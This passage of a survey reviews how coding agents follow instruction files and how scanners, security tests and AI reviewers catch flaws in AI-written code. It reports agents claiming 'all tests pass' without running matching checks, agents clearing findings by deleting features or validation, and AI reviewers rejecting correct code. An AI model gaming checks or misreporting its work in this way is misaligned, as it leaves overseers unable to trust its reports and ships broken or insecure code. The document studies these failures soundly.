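| Testing | 270 | 49% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38% |
| Development process, such as commit format | 50 | 34% |

GitHub Copilot averaged 66.0%, Claude Code 52.2% and Codex 51.2%. When the researchers dropped instructions with few relevant commits, Copilot still scored higher than Claude Code, and code details still scored higher than testing. But they didn't adjust for the different kinds of instruction in each agent's files, so Copilot may just have had easier ones. The security figure is very weak evidence because it is based on only 18 instructions.

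The split between "always" and "never" comes partly from small samples. The median instruction had three relevant commits, and 540 instructions had only one, which can only produce a rate of 0% or 100%. But chance can't explain all of it. If agents had a 60% chance of following an instruction in each commit, about 9% of instructions with five commits (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵) would be followed always or never. The actual figure for instructions with at least five commits was 86%.

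Some of the instructions that agents always followed probably describe what they would have done anyway, such as using a language's normal naming style. The study has no comparison without the instructions, so it doesn't show how much the files changed the agents' behavior.

Faulty scripts probably explain some of the instructions that agents appeared never to follow. One of the researchers reviewed 94 accepted scripts and found that only 67 checked the instruction correctly. The most common mistake was to treat an example from the context file, such as a particular file name, as the only acceptable answer, which could make a script fail every commit. The scripts also examined whole files, so an old violation elsewhere in a file could count against any agent that edited it. Other faults made scripts too lenient, and the net effect is unknown.

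Some of the split is presumably real. Each session starts with the same instructions, a similar model and much the same code, so an agent that ignores a rule once will tend to ignore it again. Voria and colleagues conclude that checking whether an agent follows a few rules gives little assurance that it follows the rest.

### Collecting a project's rules automatically

Writing instructions for an agent requires knowing the project's rules. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, built a system called RepoNorm that uses language models to collect them. It finds written rules in contribution guides, settings and automated workflows, and records where each one applies and any exceptions. For example, an instruction to use a certain tool for new tests should not be recorded as a rule for all existing tests.

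RepoNorm infers unwritten rules from the code and then looks for counterexamples. In Jinja, a Python library that fills in templates for web pages, the functions `first` and `random` both return a special "undefined" value for an empty list. RepoNorm initially inferred that every function that reduces a list to one value does this. But `sum` returns zero for an empty list, and `join` returns an empty string. RepoNorm then narrowed the rule to functions that pick one item from a list, which fits `first`, `last`, `random`, `min` and `max`.

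If doubts remain, it can search the project's change history. The accepted rules go into a folder of pages organized by the part of the project they govern, along with the evidence for them. The agent chooses which pages to read.

The researchers tested RepoNorm on 121 tasks from six fairly small Python projects, using three low-cost models. They also ran each task without extra guidance, and separately with documentation generated by a system called CodeWiki.

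In one run without guidance, Qwen 3.5 Flash added a case-sensitivity option to Jinja's `groupby` function. It wrote tests and updated the function's description, and all 171 functional checks passed. Jinja's contribution guide also requires a changelog entry in `CHANGES.rst`, which the agent didn't add.

Another omission affected how the program behaves. The library tiktoken splits text into tokens, the units that language models read. Text sometimes contains stray surrogates, which are halves of a two-part character code, and the underlying encoder rejects them. The library's main function catches that error, repairs the text and tries again. DeepSeek V4 Flash added a way to encode text in chunks but left out the repair. Simplified, the flaw and one possible fix look like this:

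```python
def encode_chunks(text, size):                     # flawed
    return [rust_encode(part) for part in split(text, size)]

def encode_chunks(text, size):                     # repaired
    text = repair_surrogates(text)
    return [rust_encode(part) for part in split(text, size)]
```

The agent's version passed all 18 functional checks for the task, because none of them used chunked text with a surrogate in it.

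The next table shows how much RepoNorm raised compliance compared with no guidance. Contribution rules include rules on tests, documentation, style and the list of changes.

| Model | All rules | Contribution rules | Rules about behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +10.8% | +45.4% | −0.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | +7.4% | +34.9% | −1.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +10.0% | +31.6% | +3.1% |

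DeepSeek's 45.4% gain is relative. The share of contribution rules it followed rose from 33.8% to 49.2%. Compliance with rules about behaviour had little room to improve, since agents already followed 88–96% of them. The explicit list of rules helped more than CodeWiki's general description of the project, which barely changed overall compliance.

With RepoNorm, the share of tasks the models solved also rose by 5.8 to 9.1 percentage points, but these gains weren't statistically significant. Solutions that passed every functional test and followed every applicable rule remained rare. DeepSeek produced the most, 10 out of 121, compared with 4 without guidance.

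RepoNorm fully captured only 35 of the 160 task-relevant rules that He et al. had compiled separately. A looser setting captured 84, but the share of accurate entries fell from 86% to 75%. Agents also used about a third more tokens with RepoNorm than without guidance.

The search for counterexamples reveals inconsistency, but it can miss an insecure practice that a project follows everywhere. Sun and colleagues found that agents already copy flaws from existing code, and a written rule that endorsed such a flaw could make this worse.

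### Instructions about security

A short request for secure code often helps, but the one-sentence reminder in LSCBench made almost no difference for one of the four models. In tests by Sun and colleagues, a reminder reduced the copying of flaws but did not stop it.

In *SecureForge*, Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026) automatically optimised the wording of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any request. They first generated harmless coding requests based on 25 CWE types, then kept those for which the model wrote code that the scanner Semgrep flagged.

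Next, they had a model rephrase each request over and over to get more variety. If *p* is the estimated chance that a request leads to flagged code, a new version replaces the old one with probability

min(1, *p*(new) / *p*(old))

A new version always replaces the old one if it causes flaws at least as often, and replaces it half the time if it causes them half as often. The collection therefore becomes more varied but still tends to produce flaws. Finally, an optimiser repeatedly rewrote the system prompt in response to Semgrep's findings and kept the versions that led to fewer findings.

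On 250 new requests, plain instructions to write secure code, even those that named the relevant weakness, still left a flaw in 23% of the results. Einstein and colleagues chose requests that tend to cause flaws, so the rate for ordinary requests should be lower. The optimised prompts cut the rate of flagged code by up to 48%, with little change in the share that passed functional tests. On 203 Python tasks from people's real sessions with agents, the share of results that passed the tests with no Semgrep findings rose by up to 13.5%.

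Semgrep both guided the rewriting and graded the results, the same weakness as in the training experiment by Improta and colleagues. The models also answered each request in a single step, without a harness or a project to explore.

Two weaknesses didn't follow the general improvement: code injection and missing login checks. Einstein and colleagues suggest that login checks require broader design decisions.

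### Where a check works better

Instructions are most useful for information that an agent can't find or guess. For example, if nobody has written down who may read a note, tests and scanners can't determine it, but a developer can specify it in one line of a context file. But agents don't always follow the rules they are given. When Truong and colleagues gave agents a project's rules in advance, compliance rose by only about nine points.

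Someone also has to keep the instruction file up to date. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated instruction file in about 90% of their choices. Adding one sentence to the instructions raised the share of choices that followed the current code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

When a program can test a rule, automatic checks work better than instructions alone. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* also cites ContextCov, a system that turns the rules in AGENTS.md into checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt. But not every rule can be turned into a check. Voria and colleagues obtained an accepted script for only 63% of the instructions that should have left evidence in a commit, and many of those scripts were wrong.

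An agent's report is a poor substitute for a check. In experiments by Yang and colleagues on AI contribution rules, some agents wrote "all tests pass" without running a check that matched the claim. A project can avoid relying on such reports by requiring its tests to pass before a merge.

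## Detection by type checkers, linters and security scanners

Static analysis tools apply their rules to every change, including those where the agent ignored an instruction. Type checkers and linters are dependable within narrow limits, but security scanners make many more mistakes. Studies that compared scanner alerts on AI-written code with independent evidence, such as attacks or expert judgement, found that scanners missed between 6% and 96% of the vulnerable programs, depending largely on the tasks.

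### Formatters and linters

Most of these tools first parse the source text into a syntax tree, which records the code's structure, such as the calls in a function and their arguments. A formatter such as Black rewrites the file in a standard layout without changing what the code does.

A linter, such as Ruff for Python or ESLint for JavaScript, checks each part of the code's syntax tree against a list of rules. Each alert gives the file, the line and the name of the rule. One common Python rule reports any exception handler whose type field in the tree is empty, so it flags `except:` but not `except Exception:`, which can hide nearly all the same errors. Ruff has a separate rule for the second form.

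### Strict type checking

A type checker works out the type of each expression and compares it with the declared types. How much it checks depends on its settings. By default, the Python type checker mypy skips the body of any function that declares no types. In the earlier example of archived notes, the function `visible` compared numeric identifiers with text, but it declared no types, so mypy would not report the mismatch.

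In strict mode, mypy reports the missing type declarations. If a programmer then declares each note's identifier as a number and `archived` as a set of strings, strict mode also reports the comparison `n.id not in archived`, because a number never equals a string.

Even mypy's strict mode accepts a `# type: ignore` comment that hides a real error, and reports only comments that hide nothing. A linter is needed to report the others. Ruff has a rule against `type: ignore` comments without an error code, and typescript-eslint, a set of ESLint rules for TypeScript, has rules against `any`, non-null assertions and unsafe casts. An agent can satisfy the Ruff rule by adding an error code and leaving the wrong type in place, so someone still has to read the suppressions.

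### One SQL injection, step by step

Security scanners differ in how much of the program they analyse. Bandit applies security checks to the syntax tree of a Python file, as Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) explain in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*. Semgrep matches patterns that look much like the code being scanned. CodeQL follows data across functions, which helps it detect SQL injection because untrusted text often enters a program far from the query.

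This kind of analysis needs a list of sources, where outside data enters, and a list of sinks, the operations that untrusted data can make dangerous. Here is the flawed query from earlier, together with a web page that calls it:

```python
@app.get("/notes")
def notes():
    owner = request.args["owner"]                  # source
    return jsonify(find_notes(db, owner))

def find_notes(db, owner):
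    query = "SELECT title FROM notes WHERE owner = '" + owner + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()            # sink
```

CodeQL would find the flaw in five steps:

1. It turns the source code into a database of functions, calls and assignments, including how values pass between them.
2. Its list of sources includes `request.args`, which holds text from the web address, so it marks `owner` as untrusted.
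3. `notes` passes that value to `find_notes`, so the mark carries over to the parameter there.
4. Joining untrusted text to fixed text gives untrusted text, so `query` gets the mark too.
5. The first argument of a database's `execute` is on the list of sinks. If CodeQL can tell that `db` is a database connection, it reports an alert with the whole path from source to sink.

CodeQL writes its results to a file in SARIF, a standard format for static analysis results. It reports nothing for the parameterised query, because the text of the command is fixed and `owner` is passed in the second argument, which isn't a sink.

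Mistakes in the lists cause both misses and false alarms. If a project uses a web framework that isn't on the list of sources, the scanner never starts a trace. False alarms often come from safeguards the scanner doesn't recognise. *QASecClaw* (2026), which describes a system for filtering scanner alerts, gives the example of input that the program has already cleaned or validated. The earlier sorting function, which checks a column name against a fixed list before pasting it into the query, could trigger such an alarm.

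Scanners that trace untrusted input can miss weaknesses in short snippets, which may not show where the input comes from. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) gave seven models 81 Python tasks designed to carry a risk of 12 types of weakness. CodeQL's queries found no instances of six of those types, including SQL injection and insecure deserialisation. The code may have been safe, but CodeQL could also have missed weaknesses in any snippet that received its input as an ordinary function argument, because it doesn't recognise such an argument as a source of untrusted data.

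### Rules for dangerous calls and settings

A scanner can often detect insecure deserialisation without tracing data, by reporting every use of an unsafe loader. Bandit's rule B301, for example, does this for Python's pickle loaders. A banned-call rule is simple and hard to evade by accident, but it also reports programs that read only files they wrote themselves. The code alone doesn't always show whether a call is safe, either, since the safety of Kimi-K3's SnakeYAML call depended on the library's version.

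Rules for settings work in a similar way. This is a public Semgrep rule for Flask, without its metadata:

```yaml
rules:
  - id: avoid_app_run_with_bad_host
    languages: [python]
    severity: WARNING
    message: Running flask app with host 0.0.0.0 could expose the server publicly.
    pattern-either:
      - pattern: app.run(..., host="0.0.0.0", ...)
      - pattern: app.run(..., "0.0.0.0", ...)
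```

The three dots stand for any other arguments, and a match with either pattern produces the message. The address `0.0.0.0` makes the server accept connections from every network the machine is on. That may be a mistake on a programmer's laptop, but a server inside a container usually needs it, and the rule flags both.

A rule for over-permissive CORS can look for a wildcard origin, but it will miss code that echoes the request's origin, because no asterisk appears there. A CodeQL query for JavaScript instead uses data-flow analysis to trace outside data (the source) to the `Access-Control-Allow-Origin` header (the sink). A library that allows every origin by default needs a separate rule to report calls that omit the origins.

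### A project's own rules

Organisations can write their conventions in the same format. The earlier example of a context file told agents to send every database query through `server/db.py`. As a Semgrep rule, that becomes:

```yaml
rules:
  - id: queries-go-through-db-module
    languages: [python]
    severity: ERROR
    message: Send database queries through server/db.py.
    pattern: $X.execute(...)
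    paths:
      exclude: ["server/db.py"]
```

`$X` matches any expression, so the rule reports every call to a method named `execute` outside the permitted file, including calls unrelated to databases.

Other custom rules examine the change rather than the resulting code. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* recommends automatic checks that flag deleted tests, a drop in the number of assertions, and unexpected edits to build settings. Teams can also adapt a scanner's own rules to reduce false alarms. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) notes that suppressing an alert affects only one place in the code, while changing the query can remove a recurring false alarm throughout the project.

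Standard rule sets catch few violations of a project's own conventions. For *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests to ten open-source projects. Most broke a project rule, such as one against printing to the console from service code. Nine free tools, including Semgrep, SonarQube and common linters, found eight of the 31 with their default or standard settings. CodeAssure, a commercial checker from Wynter's own company, found all 31. Wynter also chose the defects, so that result is weak evidence of how well the checker would do elsewhere.

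Authorisation is harder to express as a rule. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in OpenEMR, a medical-records program, that let any logged-in user amend a patient's record. The page should have required the "amendment" permission. Further down, the same file checks a different permission, but only to decide how to display the form. A rule that required a permission check somewhere in the file would therefore have missed the flaw.

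A better rule would have to name the right permission and require the check to come before the program saves anything, because models got both parts wrong. Some of their code checked only that the user had logged in, which would let through any attacker with an account, and some required administrator rights, which shut out ordinary clinicians. Even when the prompt included the relevant code, four of 18 attempts checked the permission only after processing the request. A programmer who knows the policy for this page could write a rule for it, but the next page may need a different permission.

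### Scanner accuracy on AI-written code

Three studies allow a fairly direct comparison. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026), trained reviewers judged 1,080 Python samples from GPT-4o, each for one expected weakness. Yu and colleagues ran known attacks against 28,984 working pieces of code that six models wrote for tasks based on past vulnerabilities. Lunghi and colleagues used three sets of Python tasks, and the rows below give their results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash.

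| Source | Scanner | Judged by | Programs vulnerable | Alerts that were right | Vulnerable programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firouzi and Ghafari | Semgrep | Reviewers | 39% | 52% | 54% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari | CodeQL | Reviewers | 39% | 67% | 34% |
| Yu and colleagues | CodeQL and Joern | Attacks | 76% | 87% | 60% |
| Lunghi and colleagues, BaxBench | Bandit and Semgrep | Attacks | 41% | 39% | 32% |
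| Lunghi and colleagues, SecEvalPlus | Bandit and Semgrep | Security tests | 62% | 75% | 4% |
| Lunghi and colleagues, RiskyPy | Bandit and Semgrep | Language model | 46% | 48% | 94% |

An alert is informative only if flagged programs are vulnerable more often than programs overall. On BaxBench, 39% of the flagged applications were open to attack, compared with 41% of all working ones, so an alert gave no useful information. The 94% for RiskyPy is no more informative, because the benchmark includes only tasks where a scanner had flagged a model's solution, and the scanners then flagged 90% of all the working programs, safe or not. The verdicts are also uncertain, since two experts who labelled a sample of RiskyPy programs agreed only 66% of the time.

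Yu and colleagues gave their scanners an advantage by running queries chosen for each weakness. The scanners still missed 40% of the code that the attacks broke, including code with off-by-one errors in length checks. They also flagged 27% of the code that resisted the attack, though some of those alerts may have pointed to real flaws that the attack didn't trigger.

Running a second scanner may add little. In Firouzi and Ghafari's results, Semgrep found 54% of the vulnerable samples and CodeQL found 34%, but 30% were found by both. Together they found 58%, only four points more than Semgrep alone. When both flagged a sample, they were right 76% of the time, so agreement makes an alert more credible, but counting only the alerts they agree on would miss most of the flaws. The scanners in *SecDrift* (2026) overlapped similarly. Bandit flagged all 515 suspicious programs, and Semgrep flagged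 363 of them and no others.

Some results are much more favourable. In *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026), CodeQL agreed with manual inspection on 37 of 40 programs, but the sample had equal numbers of flagged and unflagged programs. If most programs in the full set were unflagged, CodeQL would have missed a larger share of the flaws there than in the sample.

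*How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Snyk Code, a commercial data-flow scanner, on 20 web applications. The scanner found 89 of 108 vulnerabilities, each confirmed by a working attack, and took eight minutes to scan all 20 applications. The flaws it missed included authorisation problems. All five researchers work for Snyk, and they used AI assistants to plant some of the vulnerabilities.

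A clean scan is weak evidence that code is safe. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) had a language model look for flaws in 654 Python files where neither Bandit nor Semgrep had found anything, then try to exploit the flaws it found. It succeeded in 83 files (13%). Six of the confirmed flaws were missing permission checks, a weakness that neither scanner reported anywhere in the full set of 1,355 files. Most of the confirmed cases came from a benchmark of deliberately risky code, and the same model both proposed and confirmed each flaw, so 13% is not a good estimate for ordinary code.

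Scanners also miss many flaws in code written by people. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) cites earlier studies in which seven Java scanners together missed 70.9% of real vulnerabilities and C scanners missed 47–80%.

### Why most alerts can be false

The share of alerts that are right depends on how common the flaw is, even if the scanner itself doesn't change. Let *p* be the share of programs with the flaw, *r* the share of flawed programs that the scanner flags, and *f* the share of safe programs that it flags. The share of alerts that are right is

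*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

In the results from Yu and colleagues, 76% of the programs were flawed. The scanner flagged 60% of the flawed programs and 27% of the safe ones, so 87% of its alerts were right. If the same scanner checked 1,000 programs of which only 5% were flawed, it would flag 30 of the 50 flawed programs and about 257 of the 950 safe ones. Only about 10% of its 287 alerts would be right.

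The true figure for ordinary code is probably higher, because much of it contains nothing that resembles a dangerous call. The same queries did better on the projects' original code, flagging 83% of the vulnerable versions and 13% of the repaired ones. Even at those rates, if 5% of programs had the flaw, only about a quarter of the alerts would be correct.

### Giving alerts back to the agent

People who get too many false alarms tend to ignore them, but a model is more likely to act on them, which can break working code.

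Lunghi and colleagues ran the Semgrep scanner after every line a model wrote. When an alert appeared, their software deleted the flagged line and everything after it, added the alert to the prompt and let the model continue. On RiskyPy, the share of DeepSeek's programs that were both working and secure rose from 52.5% to 64.4%. The share judged secure rose by 23 percentage points, but the share that worked fell by 14. When the model criticised and revised its own code without a scanner, 63.5% of its programs were both working and secure, but it produced about ten times as much output.

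Two older Qwen2.5 models did not improve significantly. On BaxBench, the alerts cut the share of DeepSeek's applications that were both working and secure from 38.9% to 28.6%. The Flask rule shown above caused the drop. BaxBench's tests connect from outside the container that the server runs in, which works only if the server listens on `0.0.0.0`. The models removed this address in 79 of 83 cases, even though the prompt gave the task's requirements priority over the scanner's advice.

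The table shows what happened to DeepSeek's programs across all three sets of tasks after each of five rules interrupted the model. In most of the remaining cases, the alert stayed or the program had been secure without the interruption.

| What the rule flags | Cases | Fixed | Program broken | Alert gone, still insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python's standard XML parser | 99 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| A server listening on `0.0.0.0` | 78 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
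| A system command run through a shell | 45 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| `eval`, which runs text as code | 33 | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| The pickle format | 12 | 7 | 2 | 3 |

The last column includes programs with a second, unrelated flaw, so it overstates how often the model only hid the reported flaw. The Qwen models could sometimes swap in a safer XML parser but often broke the program when they had to remove `eval`, a change that requires reorganising the surrounding code.

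Counting alerts greatly overstates how much scanner feedback helps. On RiskyPy, Lunghi and colleagues tested four ways of using a scanner's alerts with each of three models. The share of working programs with no alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the share of programs that were both working and secure rose significantly in only two.

These models wrote short programs without a harness. Wynter gave findings to full agents in Claude Code and told them where each violation was and what the repair should achieve. The agents then repaired far more of the planted defects with code that still compiled and kept its feature:

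| Model | Without findings | With findings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% |

The gains were largest for rules that aren't evident from the code, which suggests that the agents mainly had trouble finding the rules rather than following them. The comparison somewhat favours the checker, because agents given its findings could make a second attempt.

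Agents often cleared a finding by deleting the new feature that contained it. CodeAssure normally reports such deletions to the agent. Agents removed the feature in 65 of 375 runs with that report turned off, and in nine with it on. Some deletions were too small for CodeAssure to detect. In two pull requests, the code that defines data formats broke a rule by importing a function from another part of the program to validate incoming data. In 21 runs across the whole experiment, the agent satisfied the rule by deleting the validation and keeping the file.

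An incomplete list of findings can also make an agent do worse than no list at all. One pull request added a required argument to a function but left four calls without it, and the checker reported only one of the four. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed that call and stopped. Without the checker, it fixed the problem every time.

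## Detection by security tests and by review

A missing permission check leaves nothing in the source text for a scanner to match. A security test can still reveal it, because the test attacks the running program and checks for the resulting harm. Human and model reviewers can also find flaws that no test covers, but their findings are less certain.

### Attacks on a running program

Suppose a project has decided that only a note's owner may read it. Here is a page that ignores this policy, with the standard repair:

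```python
@app.get("/notes/<int:note_id>")                   # flawed
def read_note(note_id):
    return jsonify(get_note(note_id))

@app.get("/notes/<int:note_id>")                   # repaired
def read_note(note_id):
    note = get_note(note_id)
    if note["owner_id"] != current_user_id():
        abort(404)
    return jsonify(note)
```

To test the page, a tester starts the application with an empty database, stores a note with a recognisable title as one user, and requests it as another. The helpers `ana` and `ben` below send requests as two logged-in users.

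```python
def test_note_is_private(ana, ben):
    note_id = ana.post("/notes", json={"title": "marker-81"}).json["id"]
    assert "marker-81" in ana.get(f"/notes/{note_id}").text
    assert "marker-81" not in ben.get(f"/notes/{note_id}").text
```

On the flawed version, the last line fails because Ben's response contains the title. The line before it checks that Ana can read her own note, because a broken server that refused everybody would also pass the last line. Any kind of refusal passes, so the test doesn't depend on how the flaw is repaired.

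A test of the CORS settings sends a request that names an unlisted website as its origin:

```python
def test_unlisted_origin(ana):
    reply = ana.get("/notes", headers={"Origin": "https://other.example"})
    allowed = reply.headers.get("Access-Control-Allow-Origin")
    assert allowed not in ("*", "https://other.example")
```

The test works without a browser because the response header shows what a browser would permit. The earlier server, which echoed every origin, fails. The repaired server passes because it omits that header, and a server that always named its own website would also pass. A wildcard fails even though it would be fine for public data, so the tester has to know which pages are public.

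Generated code can be dangerous to run, so researchers isolate it. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) ran each short program in a container with no network access, 512 MB of memory and a ten-second limit. They counted a program as secure only if it passed its functional tests and every prepared attack failed.

### Checking the test itself

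A security test is credible if it fails on the flawed version of the code and passes on the repaired one. If it passes on the flawed version, its attack doesn't work. If it fails on the repaired version, it measures something else, such as the exact wording of an error message, which was the problem with 21 SusVibes tasks.

A test that only searches the source text can satisfy both conditions and still be useless. For the YAML importer, such a test might look for the name of the safe parser setting, and this code would pass:

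```java
// TODO: use SafeConstructor
Object data = new Yaml().load(text);
```

The pasted-comment check in LSCBench guards against this. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Liu, Guan et al., 2026) reports a similar control on a model that judged whether code met its requirements. Patches that had all the expected names but empty function bodies scored 4 out of 100, compared with 98 for the code that developers had accepted.

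Even a well-validated test covers only the attacks that somebody thought of. The note test doesn't check whether Ben can delete Ana's note or read it through the search page.

Mathematical proof has the same limit. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), agents wrote security software along with formal specifications, and a theorem prover checked that the code met them. One agent swapped two fields in the calculation of encryption keys. Every proof still succeeded because nobody had specified the order of the fields, but the first encrypted message to OpenSSH, a widely used program for secure connections, failed.

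### AI reviewers from OpenAI and Anthropic

An AI reviewer reads a proposed change, usually along with some of the surrounding project, and comments on possible faults. Its precision is the share of its comments that are right, and its recall is the share of real faults it finds. Companies publish much more about precision than recall.

OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall for precision, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, because developers stop using a noisy tool. They want a comment to appear only if this sum is positive:

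P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A reviewer tuned to avoid annoying people with false alarms about ordinary bugs could report too few vulnerabilities. Suppose checking a comment costs $1 and a false alarm costs another $2. A comment about a bug that would cost $10 is then worth making if it has at least a 25% chance of being right. For a vulnerability that would cost $100, a 3% chance is enough.

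The OpenAI reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on people's pull requests. Those two rates are rough measures of precision, since an author can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one. The reviewer found more serious problems, with fewer false alarms, when it could see the whole project and run code.

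Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a more expensive system. Several agents examine a pull request in parallel, each looking for a different class of issue, and another step checks their findings against how the code behaves. The share of Anthropic's own pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. In the storage software TrueNAS, the system found a type mismatch that silently wiped the stored encryption keys each time the program synchronised them. The mistake was in older code next to the change under review.

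Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings from Anthropic's system as incorrect. The true error rate could be higher, because a busy engineer may dismiss a wrong comment without marking it. Anthropic gives no figure for the bugs the system missed.

Both companies also sell agents that look only for security flaws. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* describes an agent that first writes down what a system does and what it trusts, then searches for vulnerabilities. Where possible, it tests suspected vulnerabilities in an isolated copy of the running system. In 30 days it scanned more than 1.2 million commits and reported 11,353 critical or high-severity findings, about one per 106 commits. OpenAI reports that the false-positive rate fell by more than half during testing, but doesn't disclose the rate. Anthropic's *Claude Security* describes a step that tries to disprove each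 finding, but gives no error rates.

Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* covers a study by DryRun Security, whose review agent flagged 26 of 30 pull requests (87%) from three coding agents. The most widespread problem was broken access control. Every finished application contained code to limit repeated requests, but no agent had connected it. The article mentions no independent check of the findings, so the 87% rate depends on the accuracy of DryRun's product.

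### Blocking a change for the wrong reason

*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI reviewer that blocks an unsafe change also identifies the flaw that makes it unsafe. In one real pull request, users could supply the identifier of a saved run, and the code loaded the run without checking that it belonged to their project. An AI reviewer blocked the change because of an unrelated problem with how the page displayed secrets. A developer who fixed only that problem would have left the vulnerability in place.

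The researchers gave 31 unsafe pull requests to CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, and to their own system, PRGuard. CodeRabbit blocked 24 but named the flaw in only 16. It did worst on the 14 changes that lacked something the code needed, such as an ownership check, blocking nine and naming the flaw in three.

When a check is missing, there is no faulty line to point at, so the reviewer has to learn from other code, perhaps a similar page that has the check, that one should be there. In seven of the 31 cases, the necessary evidence was outside the files that the pull request changed, and CodeRabbit identified none of those flaws. The scanner CodeQL had relevant queries for 21 of the 31 cases but found none of the flaws.

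PRGuard, running on DeepSeek V4 Pro, named 22 flaws, but 12 of the 31 cases were vulnerabilities that PRGuard had discovered. The published counts imply that PRGuard and CodeRabbit each named 12 of the other 19. The evidence that CodeRabbit often blocks for the wrong reason is therefore stronger than the evidence that PRGuard is better.

The next table puts the published results together.

| Reviewer | What it found | False alarms | Cost |
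|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Code Review | Findings on 84% of large and 31% of small pull requests | Under 1% of findings marked incorrect | $15–25 and about 20 minutes per review |
| OpenAI, Codex review | Comments on 36% of Codex's pull requests | 46% of those comments led to a change | Not published |
| OpenAI, Codex Security | 11,353 serious findings in 1.2 million commits | More than halved, rate not published | Not published |
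| CodeRabbit, tested by Chen and colleagues | Named 16 of 31 known flaws | Blocked none of 6 sound changes | Not reported |
| PRGuard, tested by Chen and colleagues | Named 22 of 31 known flaws | Blocked 4 of 50 sound changes | Not reported |

Only the studies in the last two rows started from known flaws, so the other rows can't show how much a reviewer missed. The four AI auditors that Deng and colleagues used did much better on a practice application, but that application is public and well documented. Many of the flaws the auditors reported on live sites could not be confirmed.

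Without a filtering step, some models reject a lot of correct code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test in which 12 current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs. The models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, and all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports the same tendency to reject correct code in five models that checked ordinary code against its requirements.

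Reviewers also can't take a pull request's comments and tests on trust. Chen and colleagues point out that whoever wrote the code also wrote them, so a reviewer who reads a comment such as "access is checked elsewhere" still has to find the check.

To check project conventions, a company can give the reviewer rules taken from past reviews. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes Kleene, a system at the company GA technologies that runs on the developer's computer before anyone else sees the change. Kleene reads a short description of when each rule applies and opens the full text only of the rules that look relevant, so that a long rulebook doesn't fill the prompt.

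### A fresh session or a different model

A model that reviews its own code in the same session still has its earlier reasoning in the prompt, and might defend its choices. A new session removes that reasoning, and a different model might also notice different problems. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that reviewers built on the same model as the writer may miss the same problems.

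*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared these options on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6: ten code modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are.

A fresh session scored 28.6% and the original session 27.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026) had found a clearer advantage for the fresh session. But when Song audited the records, one set of same-session results looked unreliable, and excluding it weakened the evidence for that advantage.

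Two fresh-session reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one by Claude and one by another model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining models. Two sessions of the same model overlapped more in the errors they found (52%) than sessions of different models (37–46%), which fits the LSCBench result that different models wrote secure code for different tasks. Few of Song's planted errors resemble security flaws, and two-thirds of the material wasn't code.

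In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how review affects code. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each solved 116 programming puzzles, then reviewed their own and each other's solutions. The reviewer couldn't run anything and had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected version.

| Writer | Reviewer | Tasks passed | Fixed by review | Broken by review | Cost per task |
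|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | 91.4% | | | $0.23 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.39 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | | | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.44 |

Review by a second model made the code worse when the reviewer was weaker than the writer. GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's working programs and fixed only three broken ones. Self-review can still help, since GPT-5.5 considerably improved its own solutions. Claude also did better writing the code alone, without review, than reviewing GPT-5.5's code, and at about half the cost.

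The puzzles test whether code works, not whether it is secure. A reviewer that only commented on the code would also do less damage, because the author could reject bad suggestions.

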